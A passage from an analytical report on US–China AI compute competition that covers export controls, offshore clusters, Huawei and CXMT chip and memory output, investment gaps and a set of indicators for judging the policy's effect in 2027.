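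Some capacity is disappearing before the February deadline. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in South-East Asia that they can't deliver servers already on order, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Rhodium reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November. A Chinese developer could lose its cluster because the owner no longer wants the risk, even if the owner might have obtained a licence.

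Ordinary users in China should be the last to notice if one source is cut off. Chips already in the country can keep serving today's models, and those models will get cheaper to run. Users would suffer sooner if developers moved domestic chips from inference to training.

### Investment and revenue

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones, though some published comparisons exaggerate the difference. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calculates that America's biggest technology companies will spend around $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP. That is roughly two thirds of the worldwide total.

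Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent around $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings. The Pinsker Centre's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that all Chinese cloud providers together would spend $70 billion that year, which is less than Microsoft spent.

The website *US vs China* quotes a much larger ratio from Stanford's AI Index. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23.1 times as much as in China, which implies a Chinese total of $12.4 billion. Tencent's capital spending in a single quarter of 2026 was almost as much, so the private investment figure evidently excludes most of what the large Chinese companies spend from their own profits. It would also exclude state money, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models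 as backed by state capital.

Money isn't the main limit for the largest companies. At $40,000 per chip, Tencent's spending in that quarter would pay for 305,000 B300s, more than twice the compute of an average leading Chinese developer, but Tencent can't legally buy them. Moonshot, whose largest known offshore deal was worth $150 million, would have trouble paying for a frontier cluster even if Nvidia could legally sell it the chips.

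The difference in revenue may be harder to close. In the spring, Trivium put Chinese developers' revenue at roughly a hundredth of their American rivals'. The House committee says Chinese developers have begun to charge more for models they first offered cheaply, but they need chips to serve paying customers, as Moonshot found with K3. Having too few chips therefore limits their revenue, which leaves them less money for the next cluster.

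Revenue also affects where researchers work. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that American laboratories attract engineers from China with higher salaries and access to more compute. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* argues that China already has enough researchers and that export controls can't reduce their number. Both may be right, because a country can have plenty of good researchers and still lose some of the best to places where they can run more experiments.

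### Does a compute lead compound?

Analysts disagree more about the effect of an 8- or 12-fold compute lead than about its size. Anthropic argues that a compute lead compounds because a developer with more compute runs more experiments and finds better methods, which make the same chips more productive. If AI models do more of this research themselves, the developer can also use its extra chips to run more of them.

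In a simplified example of compounding, an American developer triples the efficiency of its methods every year, while a Chinese rival with a tenth of the compute takes two years to do the same. After two years, the American methods are 9 times as efficient as at the start and the Chinese methods 3 times, so the gap in effective compute grows from 10 times to 30 times. If AI doubled the pace of research for both, the gains over the same two years would be 81 times and 9 times, and the gap would reach 90 times.

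Copying limits this. If the Chinese developer can learn every American method within a year, its methods are never more than a year behind, however much compute its rival has. But a year's lag amounts to a factor of 3 at the slower pace and 9 at the faster one. The gap in ability can therefore grow even while the lag in months stays steady, as it did with K3.

Anthropic's best evidence is its report that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of compute as a main constraint and blame export controls for it. Feith and McGuire add that the gap in chip performance and production is widening, so any effect of compute on research should become stronger.

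Past results give this argument less support. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says that the gap between the two countries' models "narrowed dramatically" in 2025 despite the American advantage in compute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but puts AI models at parity. Epoch AI's index, by contrast, shows China's lag growing during 2025. But even there, the lag has moved up and down since 2023 without the clear upward trend that a strongly compounding lead should have produced.

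However, Chinese developers could rent American chips and copy from American models throughout that period. The record shows that they can keep up while both are available, but it is little evidence of how they would do without them.

Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would benefit from the controls it recommends. It also has a safety reason to want them. Rhodium points out that, if self-improving AI is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, American developers can risk slowing down only if Chinese developers slow down too. McGuire and the Institute for Progress don't sell models, but both have publicly defended tight controls.

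### Is enough for one laboratory enough?

Harithas, at CSIS, doubts that a country's total compute matters much. He compares compute to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs a sufficient arsenal rather than an equal one. If China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the largest American training runs, an American lead of 8 or 12 times in total compute may not matter.

The arithmetic supports his view for now. If all offshore compute disappeared and Beijing pooled a tenth of what remained, it would have about 150,000 B300e. At 30% of peak speed, those chips could in about five weeks complete a training run using ten times the compute in Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

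But the largest runs keep growing. If they grow as fast as the world's total compute, they will be about ten times larger in two years. The same pool would then need most of a year to finish one. Finishing in five weeks would take 1.5 million B300e, roughly all the compute inside China today. Harithas similarly writes that a patchwork of sources "will hit a wall" when a single run takes millions of chips.

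His starting position may also be too favourable to China. He projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. These figures count chips without adjusting for performance, and 1.9 million of China's are H20s and similar cut-down models. ChinaTalk's estimate for the same two categories, legal imports and domestic chips, is only 1.36 million H100e.

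Concentrating China's chips on one model would be difficult too. Huawei's Horinger site will probably remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028, according to Cottier and Bye. Harithas suggests that China could train one model across several data centres, but distance slows such runs. Beijing would have to decide which companies' chips to take, and nothing suggests that ByteDance plans to lend any to DeepSeek.

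Judging a laboratory by its biggest run also overlooks experiments, which use most of developers' research compute. A laboratory with barely enough compute for the final run may not have found the best way to do it. The compounding argument is strongest on this point. Harithas's view that China can manage for now is more credible because he supports the general aim of export controls, and that view doesn't help his case.

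### Do controls speed up self-reliance?

Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls push China to build its own chips sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Rhodium says other prominent technology figures agree with him. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, called Huang's departure from Nvidia in November a win for Anthropic's allies.

Some good evidence supports the argument. Huawei now sells everything it can make, and its customers help fix its software. Goujon and colleagues count a protected home market as one of China's two structural advantages, because steady demand pays for research and larger factories. American controls helped create that market by keeping Nvidia's best chips out.

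Anthropic replies that China's drive for its own chips began well before October 2022. By then, the government had already launched its Made in China 2025 programme and a national fund for the chip industry. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and rejected the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency.

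Beijing's own decisions are probably stronger evidence. It held back the H20 and the H200 even after Washington allowed them. Beijing would probably reserve customers for Huawei whatever Washington did, so lifting the controls might not make China very dependent on American chips. SemiAnalysis likewise thinks China wants to control its AI hardware for the same reasons it wanted to control its internet.

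Export controls also differ in their effect on Huawei. Limits on selling finished chips send it customers, but restricting chipmaking equipment and HBM reduces what it can make for them. While Chinese chipmakers are short of capacity, additional customers mostly raise prices, though higher prices help pay for expansion.

Rhodium's scenarios allow a rough test of Huang's argument in a strong form. If strict controls cause strong growth in Chinese chipmaking and cloud access keeps that growth weak, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Controls give the United States a larger lead in 2027, while cloud access lets it withdraw most of China's compute later. If controls have no effect on Chinese chipmaking, they also give the United States a larger lead in 2030. Controls would leave it with a smaller 2030 lead than cloud access only if they increased Chinese production by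 even more than Rhodium's strong case assumes, and that case already looks too optimistic.

Huang has a financial interest in the answer, though his argument could still be right. Nvidia sells the most chips under the policy he prefers, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) calls the Chinese market "massively lucrative" for him.

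ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats the controversy as a disagreement about timing, which seems the most useful way to see it. If AI begins to improve itself within two or three years, a 12-fold lead in 2027 could be worth a great deal, and a stronger Huawei in the 2030s would come too late to matter. If progress stays gradual, the United States would have longer to benefit from selling to China, and would regret for longer that its export controls had helped Huawei find customers.

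## Which evidence would show that the approach works or fails

Several forecasts of China's computing power can now be compared with what happened. Most of their errors came from tracking the wrong quantity, so those errors are a useful guide to what to track in 2027.

### A forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who researches controls on AI chips, forecast in early 2026 that China would acquire computing power equivalent to about 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips during the year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected licensed H200s to supply about 60% of this and Huawei chips made in China about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascend chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei through intermediaries.

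| Source | Forecast (B300e) | Later estimates (B300e) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 192,000 | 8,000–26,000 |
| Huawei | 80,000 | about 230,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 48,000 | not known |
| Total | 320,000 | about 290,000–300,000, if the third row matched the forecast |

The later estimates use the 30,000 to 100,000 H200s that have probably reached the mainland and Epoch AI's model of Huawei's production, both converted by TPP. The total came out about right, but both of its main parts were badly wrong. H200s supplied less than a tenth, and Huawei supplied more than three quarters. (Many 910Cs contain Taiwanese dies, so Grunewald may have put them in his last category. Without any 910Cs, Huawei's figure would be about 140,000 B300e, still well above his forecast.)

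Grunewald's forecast of 192,000 B300e is equivalent to between 480,000 and 730,000 H200s, depending on the conversion. If about 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, he was nearly right about how many Nvidia would send, but he wrongly expected Beijing to let them in. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a growing group of licensed buyers who had received almost nothing, so an American licence is evidence only of Washington's consent.

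He also expected a shortage of HBM to hold Huawei back. It did, but about half of the chips Huawei planned for 2026 were 950PRs, which the shortage didn't limit because they don't use HBM.

Grunewald left out rented chips because China doesn't own them. He did mention that one cluster in South-East Asia, which Oracle runs and ByteDance uses, might reach about 250,000 B300e by the summer, more than three quarters of everything he expected China to acquire. King estimated in May that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding over 60% to China's compute. A count of Chinese-owned chips doesn't include this rented compute, so it wouldn't fall if ByteDance lost access to the South-East Asian cluster.

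### Huawei's output, too low and too high

Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 production were far too low because they left out its stockpile of foreign memory. Blablová and Rahman cited a reported target of 400,000 chips. Even that was about half of the 812,000 cards that IDC later counted, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

Forecasters who correct for this by extending the recent trend could now overestimate output. Huawei's output nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, and another year of the same growth would give 2.8 million chips. But the stockpile should run out this year, so the growth it made possible can't simply continue.

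Estimates based on logic dies were instead too high. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and calculated that Huawei could have tens of millions of dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. At 50 good dies per wafer and two dies per chip, that capacity would yield 13 million chips a year, about nine times what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. SemiAnalysis presented its die estimate as an upper limit and separately expected memory supply to keep output much lower, but the estimate is easy to misquote as a forecast.

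### Eight indicators for 2027

Each cut-off below is a rough judgement and applies to the end of 2027 unless the table gives another date. "Supports" means the reading would strengthen the case that the three sources can keep Chinese models near the frontier.

| Indicator | Where to find it | Present value | Supports | Counts against | How it can deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers at CXMT | Epoch AI; Popa for yields | 30,000 a month forecast for the end of 2026; 20–30% yield | 55,000 a month, at least half usable | Yield still below 30% | Most of CXMT's wafers are for ordinary memory |
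| Huawei's shipments, including the 950DT and 960 | Epoch AI; IDC | 880,000 H100e in 2026, with 320,000 950DTs | 1.8 million H100e in 2027 | 900,000 H100e or less | Foreign memory; launches without volume |
| Frontier-scale training wholly on Chinese chips | Developers' technical reports | Xing 4, perhaps 3 × 10²⁴ operations | 7 × 10²⁵ operations and strong outside test results | No such run, or DeepSeek V5 trained on Nvidia chips | "Training" may mean only post-training |
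| Licences for offshore data centres | Company statements, congressional testimony, press | Deadline of 17 February 2027 | Licences that cover half the offshore compute | Refusals; owners find other tenants | The number of licences can hide their size |
| H200s cleared at the border | Customs data; AsiaOne | 30,000–100,000 cleared; about 600,000 in Hong Kong | 200,000 more by mid-2027 | Nvidia or the buyers send them elsewhere | Licences and sales are not deliveries |
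| Rationing and prices at AI services | Developers' notices and price lists | Moonshot stopped new subscriptions after K3's launch | Open sign-ups and falling prices as use grows | Months of limits at several developers | A popular model can sell out anywhere |
| Server trade between Malaysia and China | Epoch AI, from customs records | $3.2 billion mismatch for 2024–25 | Mismatch persists | Mismatch closes and server prices in China rise | Smugglers can change route |
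| Capability lag, August 2027 to February 2028 | CAISI, UK AISI, Epoch AI | About four to six months for K3 | Seven months or less | More than 12 months and growing | Earlier models reflect earlier compute |

Favourable figures for licences, H200s and smuggling would show that Chinese developers can still get foreign compute, but not that they could manage without it. Judging that requires the figures for memory, Huawei's shipments and domestic training.

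### Memory and chip shipments

The figure to follow at CXMT is HBM wafers a month multiplied by yield. At 30,000 wafers and a 25% yield, CXMT would get the equivalent of 7,500 perfect wafers a month. At 55,000 wafers and a 50% yield, it would get the equivalent of 27,500, or 3.7 times as much. If the yield stayed at 25%, the same expansion would less than double its output.

Headlines usually give a much larger number than CXMT's HBM capacity. *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month* (Li, 2026) gives a figure for all of CXMT's DRAM, of which HBM takes about 9% this year. CXMT could therefore have an excellent year without doing much to ease the shortage of AI chips. This may already be happening, since *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

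Downing's report is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that Chinese HBM would equip 240,000 950DTs in 2026. According to Popa, CXMT expected at the end of October to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Epoch allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, so the first chips from that production would appear around May 2027. CXMT may have made enough of an older type of HBM before then, but Huawei ships HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. If 950DT shipments rise early in 2027, smuggled memory will be as plausible an explanation as success at CXMT.

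The cut-off of 1.8 million H100e for total shipments comes from comparing Huawei with Nvidia. Epoch's forecasts imply that Nvidia's output will roughly double each year until 2028, so Huawei would have to double its output in 2027 just to keep its current share of under 4%.

Chip counts can be a misleading measure of progress. The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT, but only twice the computing power. A fixed supply of HBM would equip a third as many 960DTs and give two thirds of the total computing power. An early switch to the 960DT could look like progress while lowering the total computing power Huawei produces, unless the memory supply grows too. Counts across all Chinese makers have a similar problem. Huawei made 49% of the Chinese-made cards sold in 2025, according to IDC, but Epoch thinks it supplies 80% of the computing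 power.

Huawei's own announcements also need careful reading. In September it said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes, its name for large groups of linked chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) makes clear that these contained the older 910C, while the summary of Wallstreetcn's article said they contained the new 950. The summary must be wrong, because at 1,024 chips each, the size of the 950 system that Huawei exhibited in July, 1,000 supernodes would use more than a million 950DTs, over three times Epoch's estimate for the whole year. At 384 chips each, they would use 384,000 910Cs, which is possible.

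The first 950DT clusters are small. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes one in the southern port of Shantou that cost about $150 million and began operating in November. It is beside a landing station for undersea cables and processes queries from foreign customers, which is known in China as exporting tokens. If a 950DT costs $32,000 after the autumn price rise, the cluster can contain at most about 4,700. Another cluster, in Shanghai, holds up to 1,024. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would need 28 times as many chips as both clusters together, so deliveries there would be much better evidence that Huawei can make the chip in volume. Satellite images of the cooling equipment could help confirm those deliveries, as they did at Horinger.

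### Domestic training runs

Statements that Chinese chips are used for training will become more common, but they are weak evidence by themselves. For example, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as "beginning to power training runs", which could describe runs that differ a thousandfold in size.

The cut-off in the table, 7 × 10²⁵ operations, is close to Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. A Chinese run of that size in 2027 would be an achievement, but the largest runs anywhere may be about ten times bigger by then. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs, at 30% of their peak speed, could finish a run the size of GPT-5's in a little over two weeks and one ten times larger in just over five months. The site could therefore meet the table's cut-off and still be too small to complete a late-2027 frontier run in a convenient time.

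A failed training run would be harder to detect than a successful one because developers seldom announce failures. DeepSeek's trouble with R2, for example, became known through other people's accounts. If V5 arrives late and its technical report doesn't name the training hardware, the most likely explanation will be that DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia chips.

### Licences, borders and trade records

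BIS doesn't routinely publish its decisions on individual licences, so outsiders will have to rely on companies, officials and reporters. They may learn only which companies have licences, which can mean little, as the H200 showed. The amount of compute each licence covers matters far more. Fifty licences for small services might preserve very little, but one licence for ByteDance's cluster with Oracle could preserve more than a third of the offshore compute that Pilz and Khan count, if the cluster has reached the 250,000 B300e that Grunewald mentioned.

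Refusals may also be invisible. A data centre's owner could drop its Chinese tenant without applying for permission to keep it, and lease the same chips to an American company. Satellite images and chip inventories would not show the change.

Nvidia's accounts will become less useful for tracking the H200s in Hong Kong now that the company has stopped shipments, because a chip can enter the mainland months after Nvidia sold it. Customs records are the better source, and Epoch AI maintains a database of AI chip imports based on them.

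The same records can reveal smuggling when two countries report different values for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $37,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 86,000 chips. Epoch estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled through all routes by the end of 2025, so this would be only one route among several. If the mismatch disappears in 2027, smugglers may have stopped, or they may have moved to a country whose records are harder to compare. If Chinese server prices also rose, it would be more likely that smuggling had stopped, provided that demand and legal supply had not changed much.

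### Rationing and prices

A compute shortage affects developers' services sooner than their models. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, concludes that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI. Some rationing is therefore normal before the offshore cut has had much effect, so the useful signal is a change in the amount of rationing.

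Moonshot paused subscriptions after demand for K3 surged, but a company with ten times as many chips might have had to do the same. Months of rationing at several developers, with no new model to explain it, would be much stronger evidence of a supply problem. The evidence would be stronger still if those developers also raised prices and customers kept coming.

Price rises alone don't prove a chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the Chinese companies have good reason to charge more even if they have enough chips. Low prices can also hide a shortage, because a large company like Alibaba can sell AI at a loss to attract cloud customers while its researchers wait for chips.

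### Why weaker models will appear late

A developer that loses a cluster keeps the models it has already trained. The restrictions also take effect in stages. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027, and Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day exemption for chips already on their way.

Suppose pre-training takes three months, and post-training, testing and preparation for release take another three. A developer that began pre-training abroad in mid-November could finish by the deadline, copy the model home and release it in May. Models released in early 2027 will therefore mostly reflect compute that developers obtained before the rule, so an unchanged lag in the spring would prove little. A developer that started again in China after the deadline would release its model in August at the earliest. The table therefore uses August 2027 to February 2028, six to twelve months after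 the cut takes full effect.

If developers cut experiments first, the damage may take even longer to show. The first models trained without offshore chips could look fine, but later ones could disappoint.

Spare capacity could also hide the loss of offshore chips for a while. Corvino's count for ChinaTalk started with a minimum of 558,000 H100e for China's AI workloads, including about 128,000 for training and research. He reached 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use, with the rest in reserve, in transit or between jobs. If that is right, and offshore chips are 26% to 33% of the total, China could make up for losing all of them by using 27% to 30% of the remaining chips. That is too optimistic for training, because idle chips are often weak or scattered over many sites. Corvino's figure for training also looks low, since Pilz and Khan credit ByteDance's Seed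 team alone with 350,000 B300e. But better use of existing chips could well protect ordinary services during 2027.

### Reading the lag in late 2027

The usual measure of the lag can be calculated only after a Chinese model has matched an American one, a flaw that matters more when progress slows. If Chinese developers released nothing important for six months, the last published lag would stay the same while the true lag grew every day.

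A better measure for this purpose is the age of the oldest American model that no Chinese model has matched. GPT-5.5 Pro, from late April 2026, is a useful marker because scaling01's trend lines projected that Chinese models would reach its level in about March 2027. If one matches it by then, the earlier trend will have continued, mostly on compute from before the rule. If none has matched it by 17 August 2027, the lag will already be almost 16 months, longer than any Epoch found between 2023 and 2025.

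A nine-month lag, the figure in Ahmed's warning, would be much less conclusive. Chinese models have recovered from a lag that long before, although their developers could still rent Nvidia chips freely then. According to ServerNews, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the rule to hurt Chinese AI in the short term but speed up work on domestic alternatives. If he is right, the lag could grow in late 2027 and shrink later, so a bad result in the test period might be temporary.

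The tighter policing of distillation since September could weaken the same models at the same time as a loss of offshore compute, which would make the two effects hard to tell apart. Comparing ByteDance with DeepSeek may help to separate them. ByteDance has the most offshore compute to lose, and the American security agencies did not name it among the companies they accused of copying. They did name DeepSeek, which seems to depend less on offshore chips. If ByteDance's models fell behind DeepSeek's in late 2027, lost compute would be the more likely cause. If DeepSeek's fell behind instead, the more likely cause would be the loss of access to American models' outputs. The comparison would fail if ByteDance got a licence for its main cluster. Evaluators would also need to test ByteDance's models as closely as they test DeepSeek's, which they have not done so far.
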